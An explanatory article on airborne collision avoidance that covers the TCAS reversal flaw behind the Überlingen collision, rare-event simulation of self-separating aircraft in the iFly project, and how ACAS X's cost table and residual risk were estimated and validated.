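The Tupolev's TCAS computer survived the crash and held data from both aircraft. The table gives selected moments from the BFU report, with rates of descent in feet per minute.

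| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Tupolev's descent | Boeing's descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:56 | 7.11 | 155 | 0 |
| 21:35:04 | 5.48 | 1,072 | 377 |
| 21:35:10 | 4.30 | 1,871 | 1,462 |
| 21:35:16 | 3.12 | 2,227 | 2,047 |
| 21:35:20 | 2.34 | 2,377 | 2,617 |
| 21:35:25 | 1.40 | 1,920 | 2,370 |
| 21:35:31 | 0.24 | 1,841 | 2,392 |

The computer stored heights in steps of 128 feet, and the two aircraft were never more than one step apart. The Tupolev had the lower transponder address, so only its TCAS could start a reversal. Instead, at 21:35:24, it issued the stronger advice "increase climb". The aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet.

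Chabert concludes that TCAS operated according to its specification, but that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose. By a rough calculation, a reversal at 21:35:10 would have produced a little over 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Ten seconds later, it would have produced only about 300 feet, because the Boeing's crew would first have had to stop a much faster descent. This assumes that the Tupolev kept descending as it did and that the Boeing's crew responded in the standard way for reversal advisories, after 2.5 seconds and with a somewhat stronger acceleration.

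### The other causes

The BFU lists two immediate causes of the collision. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend even after TCAS advised them to climb. The BFU does not list the reversal logic among the causes.

The first cause stemmed from how the Swiss provider, Skyguide, organised its night shifts. A second controller had left to rest at about 21:15, a practice management had tolerated for years. Controllers at Karlsruhe, in Germany, received an automatic conflict alert at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times without success. An alert sounded in the Zurich control room at 21:35:00, but nobody there heard it. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* that Skyguide accepted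 the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

The rules at the time, which the BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory, help explain the crew's decision to descend. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere, the airline's instructions prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS advisories when the two conflicted. European training guidance from 1998 also prioritised TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course without simulator training, and according to their airline they had never faced a TCAS event in flight.

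The controller did not know about the advisories either. TCAS equipment could send them to the ground automatically, but the link was not yet in use. A working reversal might have prevented the collision, but so might a second controller, a telephone call or a clear rule about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller.

### The correction and its simulated benefit

EUROCONTROL's analysts drafted a first correction, CP112, in 2000. It detected when a crew was flying against its TCAS advisory and made a reversal easier. A follow-up project that began in May 2003 produced an improved version, CP112E, which changed the logic in two main ways.

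The new TCAS logic monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew is flying against the advisory, it projects the aircraft's actual motion instead of assuming compliance. It can also reverse an advisory when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other, if it repeatedly predicts too small a vertical gap at the closest point. Both aircraft can usually make this prediction, so the one with the lower address can start the reversal even if the other crew is at fault. *Separation Anxiety* (Rosenkrans, 2009) gives an example in which one crew descends against a climb advisory and the new logic immediately reverses the advisories on both aircraft.

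Several teams simulated the change. The table gives the risk ratio for encounters in which both aircraft have TCAS and one crew ignores it. This ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. MITRE is an American research organisation. All the figures come from Zeitlin and colleagues.

| Team | Encounter model | Version 7.0 | With CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|
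| MITRE | US | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | European | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | ICAO | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team | European | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| European team | ICAO | 11.0% | 7.0% |

The risk fell in every case, but the two teams that used ICAO's model produced estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any single percentage. The improvements are modest because most of these encounters do not involve the flaw. In simulations of the dangerous pattern alone, Lincoln Laboratory found 46% fewer near mid-air collisions. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach and leave little time to detect that a pilot is not complying.

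### Why the defect stayed in service

Rarity is a weak explanation for the whole delay. No airline would have encountered the flaw often, and the early estimates rested on simulations and a handful of events. But the analysts had already called such encounters operationally realistic in 2000, and they had real cases by early 2002. In Aven's terms, the collision was a black swan only for people who had not seen the analysts' work.

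The risk of making other encounters worse was a more serious obstacle. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS consists of many interacting if-then rules, so even a small change requires extensive analysis. Reviewers found that CP112 could help in only about half of the relevant cases because of the transponder address rule, and that it worsened one class of encounters in the US model. Removing the address rule might have caused problems between aircraft with old and new versions. Version 7.0 also sometimes issued unnecessary reversals when both pilots were complying, and a change that simply made reversals easier could have aggravated this.

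Zeitlin and colleagues estimated how often near mid-air collisions would occur that the new logic would have prevented, and how often ones would occur that the old logic would have prevented. If every pilot always complied, the change would do slightly more harm than good, with a risk of about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour from changing the logic and 10⁻¹³ from keeping it. Below about 99% compliance, keeping the old logic was riskier, and as compliance fell further, its risk soon reached about seven times that of the new logic. Recordings around Boston showed that compliance was far below 99%, so the new logic was the safer choice. Most pilots there did not respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction.

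The reviewers also simulated 5 million deliberately severe encounters and found no class of encounter that the new reversal logic handled poorly. But a manual review of the proposed code found a few significant logical errors, so some of the caution was justified.

This testing caused only part of the delay. TCAS units from different manufacturers must work together worldwide, so a change needed agreement on a common standard and then action by regulators. In July 2004, Chabert had a mature draft of CP112E but was still waiting for the responsible committee at RTCA, the American standards body, to resume work. The committee's safety analysis followed in 2005. In 2006, American and European regulators were still examining how to require the change. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) tested it again with a newer model of US traffic.

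Version 7.1 fixed both the reversal flaw and a second problem, which EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) says was discovered in 2003. Pilots often responded wrongly to the advisory "adjust vertical speed", so the new version replaced it with "level off". After the first European certification of upgraded equipment, FlightGlobal reported that EASA proposed to require version 7.1 on new aircraft by March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015. The proposed deadline for existing aircraft was more than 13 years after the collision and nearly 16 years after analysts had identified the reversal flaw.

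## Aircraft that separate themselves: simulating collisions too rare to sample

TCAS acts only in the last minute or so before a possible collision. In 1995 an RTCA task force proposed moving much of the controller's work into the cockpit. Under this proposal, called "free flight", crews would choose their own routes and use on-board software to keep clear of other aircraft, without a controller's instructions. Each aircraft would broadcast its position and velocity by radio, a technique called ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), and receive the same data from its neighbours. Controllers' workload would then no longer limit the amount of traffic.

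Researchers disagreed about whether self-separation could be safe in busy airspace. According to Blom and Bakker's *Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation* (2011), some believed it could handle far more traffic than controllers did, while others believed it could not be safe enough over Europe. Both groups accepted it for quiet airspace, but neither knew at what traffic level it would become unsafe. The dispute also held back its use in quiet airspace, because airlines had little reason to buy advanced equipment for regions where they rarely flew.

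Settling the question required estimating a collision rate near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for free flight, which existed only as a design. The planners of reduced vertical separation could at least measure the altimeters of aircraft already in service.

### How the aircraft would resolve conflicts

The European research project iFly (2007 to 2011) designed a concept called Autonomous Aircraft Advanced (A3) to handle three to six times the traffic of 2005. Under A3, every aircraft carries the same software, which proposes course changes for the crew to approve.

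In the version that Blom and Bakker simulated, the software first looks for conflicts ten minutes ahead, using the flight plans that the aircraft broadcast. Two plans conflict if they bring aircraft at the same level within 5 nautical miles of each other. The aircraft nearer its destination has priority, and the other must find a plan that is conflict-free for the next 15 minutes. If none exists, it takes the plan that comes closest to the required spacing and broadcasts that it is "handicapped". This raises its priority, so other aircraft have to work around it.

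If a conflict is still unresolved three minutes before it would occur, priority no longer applies, and every aircraft that detects the conflict turns without waiting for the others. At both ranges the software looks for the smallest turn, up to 60 degrees, that avoids all predicted conflicts.

Planning ahead matters because a turn that solves one conflict can create another. An earlier concept, designed for free flight over the Mediterranean, resolved conflicts only at short range. When Blom and colleagues simulated it in dense traffic, its manoeuvres created almost as many conflicts as they solved.

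### Agent-based risk models

Safety analysts conventionally list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. This is difficult for self-separation, where the danger may come from the timing of many small events in several cockpits. An agent-based risk model instead represents each pilot and piece of equipment separately, along with how they affect one another. Analysts then simulate many flights and observe which combinations of events lead to accidents.

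In the A3 model, each aircraft has two pilots, navigation and guidance equipment, and separation software. All aircraft share the navigation satellites and radio frequencies. Blom and Bakker described these parts with Petri nets, which are diagrams of the states something can be in. The separation software, for instance, can be working, failed or corrupted. A token marks the current state and moves to another when certain conditions hold. Tokens can also carry changing quantities, such as an aircraft's position, and the state of one net can trigger or block a change in another.

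The pilot flying has one goal at a time, such as dealing with an emergency or resolving a conflict, and a memory for goals that have to wait. The pilot switches between a careful mode, with moderate speed and few errors, and a hurried mode that is faster but more prone to error.

Suppose an engine fails on an aircraft that is due to give way to another. The pilot deals with the engine first, while the other crew, which has priority, flies on. By the time the pilot returns to the conflict, a third aircraft has changed its plan and blocked the easiest turn. The model can produce this sequence from its separate rules for pilots, engines and priorities, without an analyst writing it in.

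The drawback is a very large model. Each aircraft needs 40 nets and all aircraft share three more, so a simulation of eight aircraft has 323 nets. Their states can combine in about 10¹¹⁵ ways. The model also has 164 numerical inputs, which Blom and Bakker took from the literature, statistics and interviews with experts.

### Splitting a collision into less rare steps

Plain Monte Carlo is too slow for probabilities near 10⁻⁹, so Blom and Bakker used splitting, also known as the interacting particle system, in which each simulation run is a "particle". The method relies on the fact that two aircraft cannot collide without first coming within 5 nautical miles of each other, then 4, then 3. The probability of a collision is therefore a product of larger probabilities:

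P(collision) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Here p₁ is the probability of reaching the first distance, and each later p is the probability of reaching the next distance after reaching the one before. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a series of decreasing distances, for example 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 nautical miles, and finally contact.
2. Start n runs with random conditions. Stop each run when two aircraft come within the first distance or when the simulated period ends.
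3. Record the fraction of runs that reached the distance, and discard the others.
4. Copy the surviving runs until there are n again. Each copy starts from the exact state of its parent, including positions, equipment failures and the pilots' current tasks, but receives new random numbers from then on.
5. Continue the copies to the next distance and repeat. At the end, multiply the recorded fractions.

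Suppose there are seven levels, and 500 of 10,000 runs reach the next level each time. The estimate is then

0.05⁷ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Every step counts an event that happens in one run out of 20, so the computer never has to wait for a rare one. If the runs were independent and all had the same chance of reaching the next level, the relative error would be

√[m(1 − p)/(np)] = √[7 × 0.95/(10,000 × 0.05)] ≈ 12%.

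Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹¹ complete runs for the same accuracy, compared with 70,000 partial runs here. In this ideal case, the exact spacing of the levels matters little. For example, thirty levels with a 50% chance each and 2,250 runs per level (67,500 runs in total) would estimate a similar probability with about the same accuracy.

Copying a run is valid only if its present state contains everything that affects its future (the Markov property). If a pilot's reaction depended on an alert two minutes earlier, the state would have to include that alert. The type of Petri net that Blom and Bakker used guarantees this property, and under certain technical conditions the estimate converges to the model's true probability as the number of runs grows.

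With a limited number of runs, the actual error can be much larger than the ideal error. Copies share ancestors, so after several levels most of the 10,000 runs may descend from a handful of early ones. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, warn that this loss of diversity makes the estimate vary widely, and that quite often the simulation produces no accident at all. Blom and Bakker repeated the whole procedure ten times for encounters between two aircraft, which gives some idea of the variation. But the results can agree closely and still be wrong if every repetition misses the same kind of accident.

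### Subset simulation

Splitting also needs enough randomness after the start of a run. If an aircraft's initial position and speed almost entirely determine its path, the aircraft follows nearly the same path in every copy of the run, and copying adds no information. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) points out that in this case the interacting particle system is no more efficient than plain Monte Carlo.

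An alternative, subset simulation, comes from civil engineering, where engineers use it to estimate how likely an earthquake is to destroy a structure. It also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it varies the starting conditions. With a level probability of 10%, the computer simulates 1,000 random starting conditions and ranks them by how close the aircraft come. The distance that separates the closest 100 from the rest becomes the first level, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

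Each of these 100 cases starts a chain of ten. The computer slightly changes the starting conditions and simulates again. It rejects any change that takes the aircraft back outside the level and accepts the others with a probability that keeps likely conditions more common than unlikely ones. After a rejection, it counts the previous case again. It then uses the resulting 1,000 cases to set the next level. At 10% per level, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ needs five levels and one of 10⁻⁹ needs nine.

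Mishra and colleagues designed the method for unmanned aircraft whose sensors give an uncertain picture of nearby traffic, and it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of ten or more. It is less suitable for a model like A3. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak of Boeing note that one form of the method assumes a system whose probabilities stabilize over time, while a flight has a beginning and an end and involves human decisions.

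They also warn that search methods can converge on one small region of failures and neglect the others, which can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. Their basic method divides the whole range of inputs into rectangles. In their example, an airliner descends between two mountains with a faulty altimeter, and the main uncertain inputs are the altitude error and the time the pilot takes to notice it. The method splits the rectangles where the aircraft comes close to the ground into smaller ones, then adds up the probabilities of those that end in a crash. This works well with a few inputs, but the number of rectangles can grow very quickly as inputs are added.

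### Results from the iFly simulations

Blom and Bakker tested A3 in three situations. In the first, two aircraft approached each other head-on. In the second, eight aircraft started on a circle about 173 nautical miles across and flew towards its centre. The third was dense random traffic. The table shows the simulations with standard inputs. Its splitting column gives the number of repetitions and the number of runs in each repetition.

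| Situation | Plain runs | Splitting runs | Approaches within 3 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 28 million | 10 × 80,000 | 1 in 5,000 encounters |
| Eight aircraft | 14 million | 12 × 15,000 | 1 in 1,000 per aircraft |
| Random traffic | 3,560 | 1 × 120,000 and 45 × 10,000 | None closer than 2 nautical miles |

Each aircraft's chance of coming within 3 nautical miles of another was only five times as high with eight aircraft as with two, although each had seven others to avoid instead of one. Without conflict resolution, about a third of the aircraft in the eight-aircraft case would have collided.

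To find out what caused the remaining risk, Blom and Bakker changed the inputs in turn. Halving the crews' response times made little difference with two aircraft, but with eight it removed a cluster of cases in which aircraft came within 2.5 to 3 nautical miles of each other. Making the satellite navigation, ADS-B and separation software ten times more reliable cut the probability of a collision between two aircraft tenfold, but did not change the probability of their coming within 3 nautical miles. Equipment failures therefore caused the collisions but not the smaller losses of spacing.

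The main test of capacity used random traffic. Blom and Bakker started from one of Europe's busiest areas, near Frankfurt, where 17 aircraft were flying within one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude on a day in July 1999. They quadrupled that density, to about three times that of the busiest traffic in 2005. The simulation placed eight aircraft at the same level in a square 62 nautical miles wide and surrounded it with identical copies, so that a few aircraft could represent endless traffic. The software had ten minutes to sort out the random starting positions before counting began.

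Even with splitting, no two aircraft came closer than 2 nautical miles in any run at this density. At twice the density, two aircraft came to exactly that distance in one run. The simulation therefore showed that A3 resolved conflicts very well, but did not produce a collision rate.

Blom and Bakker filled the gap with a separate calculation. They ran the simulation with ADS-B out of service for every aircraft at once, a failure they attributed to an overloaded radio frequency. They then multiplied the results by 10⁻⁶, their assumed probability of such an outage:

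collision rate ≈ P(outage) × collision rate during an outage

This calculation used a short-range spacing of 5 nautical miles instead of the 3 in the original design. It gave a collision risk of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour, about five times the target. Dividing that risk by 10⁻⁶ implies that each aircraft would have a fatal collision about once every 80 flight hours during an outage.

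They derived the target from ICAO's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each of the three dimensions, or 15 × 10⁻⁹ in total. They divided this by four, so that fourfold traffic would not cause more accidents overall, which gave 3.75 × 10⁻⁹. The simulation covered only the two horizontal dimensions, so they used two-thirds of that, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

Blom and Bakker concluded that A3 could safely handle three times the traffic of 2005 if either ADS-B outages became five times less likely or a future version of TCAS reduced the risk five times as much as they already expected it to. An outage probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about half a minute a year, and the first condition would reduce that to about six seconds. They also wrote that A3 may be safe at up to six times the traffic of 2005, but the evidence for this is much weaker because they calculated the effect of an outage only for the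 threefold density.

### The failure that the levels missed

Splitting did not reach the most important failure because Blom and Bakker defined the levels by distance. If an outage has a probability of 10⁻⁶ at the start of a run, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 starting runs contains one. In the runs that reach the first level, the aircraft are close for ordinary reasons, such as a late turn. Copying these runs does not make an outage at the start more likely, because the copies start with working radios too, and in nearly all of them the software separates the aircraft before they come closer.

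Better levels would account for progress towards a failure as well as distance. Blom and Bakker had a more elaborate form of splitting that could assess equipment failures in two-aircraft encounters, but they had not yet extended it to larger groups. For dense traffic, they had to select the outage themselves and simulate it separately. This is sound for a failure that analysts already suspect, but it gives up part of the advantage of agent-based models, which can produce accidents nobody has listed. The splitting runs and the outage calculation might both have missed a rare combination of two other failures that was just as dangerous.

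This part of the collision risk is also proportional to the assumed 10⁻⁶, so it would be ten times higher if outages were ten times more frequent. Blom and Bakker used a fixed probability of an overloaded frequency, although overload should become more likely as traffic grows and more aircraft broadcast. Their second condition has a related weakness, because airliners usually send ADS-B messages on 1090 MHz, the frequency on which TCAS receives transponder replies. Congestion could therefore impair ADS-B and TCAS at once, causing a common-mode failure of the separation software and its backup.

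### Events outside the model

The estimated risk did not include events missing from the A3 model. The model had no weather, although a line of thunderstorms could force many aircraft to change their plans at once. Its aircraft could not climb or descend to resolve conflicts. It also left out TCAS, so it could not show whether TCAS and the A3 system would give conflicting advice.

Blom and Bakker included other events, but perhaps with the wrong probability. They assumed satellite navigation would be down with probability 10⁻⁵, about five minutes a year. Jamming could easily cause longer outages in some regions.

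Blom and Bakker acknowledged that they had validated little of the model. The only experts who had reviewed it had helped to build it. Nobody had compared the behaviour of the simulated pilots and equipment with independent data, and the analysis of possible errors was incomplete. They did not claim that the model was equal to a real operation. The project's final report, iFly (2012), also describes a second round of design that refined A3 after the first version.

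Later work supports the conflict resolution logic more than the collision estimate. Blom and Bakker reported that even extremely high traffic did not cause a phase transition, a sudden change in the traffic's overall behavior. *iFly in BlueSky* describes a test of the A3 logic in a different simulator, at three traffic densities. A3 produced substantially fewer conflicts and losses of separation than a method that used only the aircraft's current positions and velocities. Such comparisons help in choosing an algorithm, but they do not show how often all aircraft will lose their radio data at the same time.

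Self-separation remains a research topic. NASA includes it in a proposal called Digital Flight. *D(emo)-CRAT Demonstration and Final Report* (Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) applies agent-based risk models to drones that fly close to one another.

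## ACAS X: estimating how much collision risk remains

The slow repair of the TCAS reversal logic showed how hard the system's hand-written rules were to change. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its developers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how undesirable each outcome is. A computer then calculates in advance the best advisory for every situation. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives the same kinds of vertical advisories as TCAS.

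The result is a table of millions of numbers, too many for anyone to check line by line. To get the table accepted, the developers had to estimate how much collision risk remained when aircraft used it.

### From rules to a table of costs

ACAS Xa describes an encounter by five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Using this time to summarise all the horizontal geometry, which vertical advisories cannot change, keeps the table to a practical size. For instance, 40 height differences, 25 vertical rates for each aircraft, 40 times and 10 previous advisories give 10 million combinations, or states. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) also reports up to 10 million states. A desktop computer took about ten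 minutes to calculate the table, which filled about 300 megabytes.

The developers assign a penalty to each undesirable event. The largest is for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it and reversing it carry smaller penalties. The expected cost J of a state s is then

J(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

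where a is an advisory (or no advisory), C is its immediate penalty, and P is the probability that the next state will be s′. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where it knows the cost of each state, and works backwards one step at a time. This technique, called dynamic programming, takes every possible sequence of states into account without listing them.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for an NMAC and 50 for an advisory. In one state, the probability of an NMAC is 0.8% without an advisory and 0.1% with a climb. The expected penalty is 80 for doing nothing and 10 + 50 = 60 for climbing, so the system advises a climb. If the probability without an advisory were only 0.4%, the expected penalty for doing nothing would be 40, and the system would not issue an advisory. The penalties therefore determine how much risk the system allows to avoid an unnecessary alert.

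TCAS assumes one standard pilot response, but the model behind ACAS X includes a range of response delays and lets the other aircraft, the intruder, accelerate at random. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, ACAS X may delay its advisory until it becomes clearer which will be higher. This delay surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

In flight, ACAS X does not know the exact state, because its sensors are imperfect. It therefore weights the costs of several possible states by their probabilities. Suppose the intruder is above with probability 60% and below with probability 40%:

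| Choice | Cost if above | Cost if below | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 90 | 30 | 66 |
| Descend | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| No advisory | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The system advises a descent. If the probabilities were equal, climbing and descending would each have a cost of 60, and the system would wait. TCAS cannot weigh the alternatives in this way because it works from a single best estimate of the position. ACAS X still relies on a simplification, since its stored costs are calculated as if the system will know all later positions exactly.

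### How analysts build an encounter model

To test the table, analysts need millions of realistic close encounters, far more than radars record. They generate these encounters with an encounter model, which is a statistical model fitted to recorded traffic. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the US model used for ACAS X. Its data came from more than 120 radars between December 2007 and August 2008. The data cover about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with transponder codes assigned by controllers, and 2.9 million hours by aircraft using the general code for visual flight.

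The analysts combined the radar reports into tracks, then searched for pairs of aircraft close enough to involve a collision avoidance system. They excluded formation flights and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) reports about 1,600 encounters a day and 427,367 in total. The first such model, from the 1980s, used 1,683 encounters.

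The analysts extracted variables such as altitude, speed, vertical rate, turn rate and angle of approach from each encounter. They then built two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. One network generates the start of an encounter, and the other generates the motion by drawing each aircraft's next vertical rate, turn rate and acceleration from probabilities that depend on its present situation.

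The analysts fill in the tables by counting. Suppose the tracks contain 2,000 moments at which an aircraft was level in a certain altitude layer and class of airspace. If the aircraft was still level at the next moment in 1,900 of them, climbing in 60 and descending in 40, the probabilities are 95%, 3% and 2%. Drawing repeatedly from these probabilities produces a complete flight path, which can include several turns and changes of climb. Earlier models allowed only one manoeuvre in each dimension.

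An algorithm chose the arrows by scoring how well each possible network fit the radar data. In a related model for visual flight, the best network for motion needed 9,296 probabilities, while one with every possible arrow would have needed 7,651,840, too many to estimate from the available tracks. The smaller network treats variables with no arrow between them as independent once the variables that connect them are known. It can therefore generate combinations that do not appear in the radar data. But if the algorithm leaves out an arrow that matters only in unusual conditions, the model will give some corner cases the wrong probability.

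The model covers only about the last minute before the closest approach. It also does not represent airways, approach paths or specific locations, so a danger created by the layout of one airport would be hidden in the national average.

### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

Analysts count NMACs instead of collisions because collisions are rarer and harder to detect in simulation. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision. A simulator can detect an NMAC from the positions of two points, without modelling the shapes of wings and tails. The NMAC limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a 99-foot pass would no longer count if the aircraft were two feet farther apart. The limit reflects the size of aircraft with pilots on board, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

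The usual safety measure is again the risk ratio, which compares NMACs with and without the system. Suppose analysts simulate a large set of encounters without any system, and 10,000 end in an NMAC. They then run the same encounters with ACAS X. Of the original 10,000 NMACs, 67 still occur, and 81 encounters that had been safe now end in one. The risk ratio is

(67 + 81) / 10,000 = 1.48%.

Analysts call the 67 cases unresolved and the 81 induced. They examine induced cases more closely, because the system's own advice caused them.

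A risk ratio gives only the relative benefit, so converting it into an accident rate requires knowing how often dangerous encounters happen. If aircraft without a system had one NMAC per 100,000 flight hours, a ratio of 1.48% would leave about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per flight hour and fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions. The collision estimate assumes that the same share of NMACs are collisions with and without the system.

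### Importance sampling

Even in simulated close encounters, a good collision avoidance system rarely allows an NMAC. Splitting, which Blom and Bakker used for self-separating aircraft, copies the runs that come closest to failure. Importance sampling instead draws dangerous encounters more often than the encounter model would and reduces their weight in the result. With n encounters, the estimated probability is

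P̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of encounter xᵢ in the encounter model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the distribution the analysts sample from. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the intruder makes a late manoeuvre in one encounter out of 1,000. A tenth of these end in an NMAC, and no other encounters do, so the true probability is 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 ordinary encounters, analysts would expect a single NMAC. If they include a late manoeuvre in half of the encounters, they would expect 500. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

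500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴.

Its relative error is about 4%. Plain sampling would need more than 5 million encounters for the same accuracy.

A poor choice of q can produce an estimate that is too low but appears precise. Suppose slow overtaking encounters are also dangerous. They make up 2 in 1,000 encounters in the model, and a tenth of them end in an NMAC, which raises the true probability to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The analysts chose q with only late manoeuvres in mind, so slow overtaking occurs once in a million encounters under q. A sample of 10,000 then has a 99% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the estimate stays near 10⁻⁴, with an apparent error of 4%, although the true value is three times as high.

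The method is still unbiased, but only because about one sample in 1,000 includes an overtaking NMAC. That event has a weight of 2,000 and raises the estimate to 0.2. Nearly all other samples give an estimate that is too low. This error is hard to detect from the weights. They should average 1 over the whole sample, and here they would average about 0.998, a shortfall smaller than their normal chance variation.

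### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampling distribution would contain only encounters that end in an NMAC, in proportion to their probability in the encounter model. Analysts cannot construct it without already knowing which encounters those are. The cross-entropy method approximates it in stages, using a simple family of distributions such as normal curves. Cross-entropy measures how poorly one distribution matches another.

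At each stage, the computer simulates a batch of encounters and keeps, for example, the 10% that came closest to an NMAC. It weights these by p/q, fits a new curve to them, and draws the next batch from that curve.

Suppose an NMAC occurs when an intruder flies more than 400 feet above its expected height. In the encounter model, the deviation from expected height follows a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation 100 feet, so an NMAC occurs about once in 32,000 encounters. The table shows how the mean of the sampling curve would change with large batches if the standard deviation stayed the same.

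| Stage | Mean of the curve | Encounters kept | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ft | Above 128 ft | 175 ft |
| 2 | 175 ft | Above 304 ft | 332 ft |
| 3 | 332 ft | Above 400 ft | 423 ft |

About six in ten encounters drawn from the final curve end in an NMAC, and the analysts use this curve for the importance sampling estimate. However, the method relies only on encounters it has already drawn, so it too may miss a whole group of failures, such as the overtaking encounters above.

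### Risk, alerts and fifteen months of tuning

A system that alerted constantly could achieve a low risk ratio in simulation, but pilots might stop trusting it. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*, therefore measured safety and alerts together. They simulated millions of encounters from the US model with both systems:

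| Risk ratio | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Induced | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

Holland and colleagues found that ACAS X left 59% less collision risk than TCAS. The absolute values are less certain than the comparison. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported risk ratios of 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for an earlier ACAS X, or 46% less risk. The TCAS figure was much lower in the later study, probably because the test conditions differed. Holland and colleagues also used a standard model of pilot response, so their results may not hold if pilots ignore advisories mainly in the most dangerous encounters.

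Researchers compared alerts by replaying more than 100,000 encounters recorded in 21 busy areas around US airports. Over 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were flying 500 feet apart vertically under visual procedures. ACAS X gave 59% fewer alerts than TCAS according to the paper's summary, but 50% fewer according to another passage. Advisories to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most, fell by 28%, those to cross the other aircraft's altitude by 53%, and reversals by about two-thirds. Pilots had to strengthen their manoeuvre slightly more often because ACAS X tends to start with the mildest advice it calculates to be safe.

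These recordings somewhat favour ACAS X because they include only encounters in which TCAS issued an alert, so they cannot be used to measure how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS did not. The developers partly covered this gap with separate models of particular procedures. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, so the developers created a separate table, called ACAS Xo, for those operations.

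The developers took 15 months and nine versions of the table to reach the 2013 results. The first version had a lower risk ratio than TCAS, but it issued nearly five times as many reversals. In one simulated encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The table was optimal for the penalties the developers had chosen, but those penalties did not reflect what a pilot could follow. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and set an infinite one for any further reversal.

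Using the same encounters to tune and then evaluate a system can make it look better than it is. As one safeguard, the developers calculated the table with a simpler model than the data-based encounter model they used to test it. They also ran safety checks with a European encounter model.

### Flight tests and operational evaluation

Crews flew ACAS Xa through 279 scripted encounters during two series of development flights. Katz and colleagues report that the team used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. The flights also revealed performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts.

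By the rule of three, even 279 random encounters without a failure would show only that the chance of failure was probably below about 1%. The team chose geometries in which the aircraft could stay safely apart throughout, rather than sampling encounters at random. The flights therefore served to check the simulation, and the estimate of remaining risk still came from the simulation.

ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic, mainly to find out whether its alerts were acceptable in service. This operational evaluation led to changes in the traffic alert logic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Simulations with standard assumptions about surveillance errors had not been enough to settle these details.

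Once deployed, both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory. Regulators and researchers collect these reports to look for further problems.

### What formal verification proves

Simulation covers many encounters but never all. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that meets stated assumptions. Researchers have applied it to ACAS X using hybrid system models, which describe flight with differential equations and advisory changes as discrete steps.

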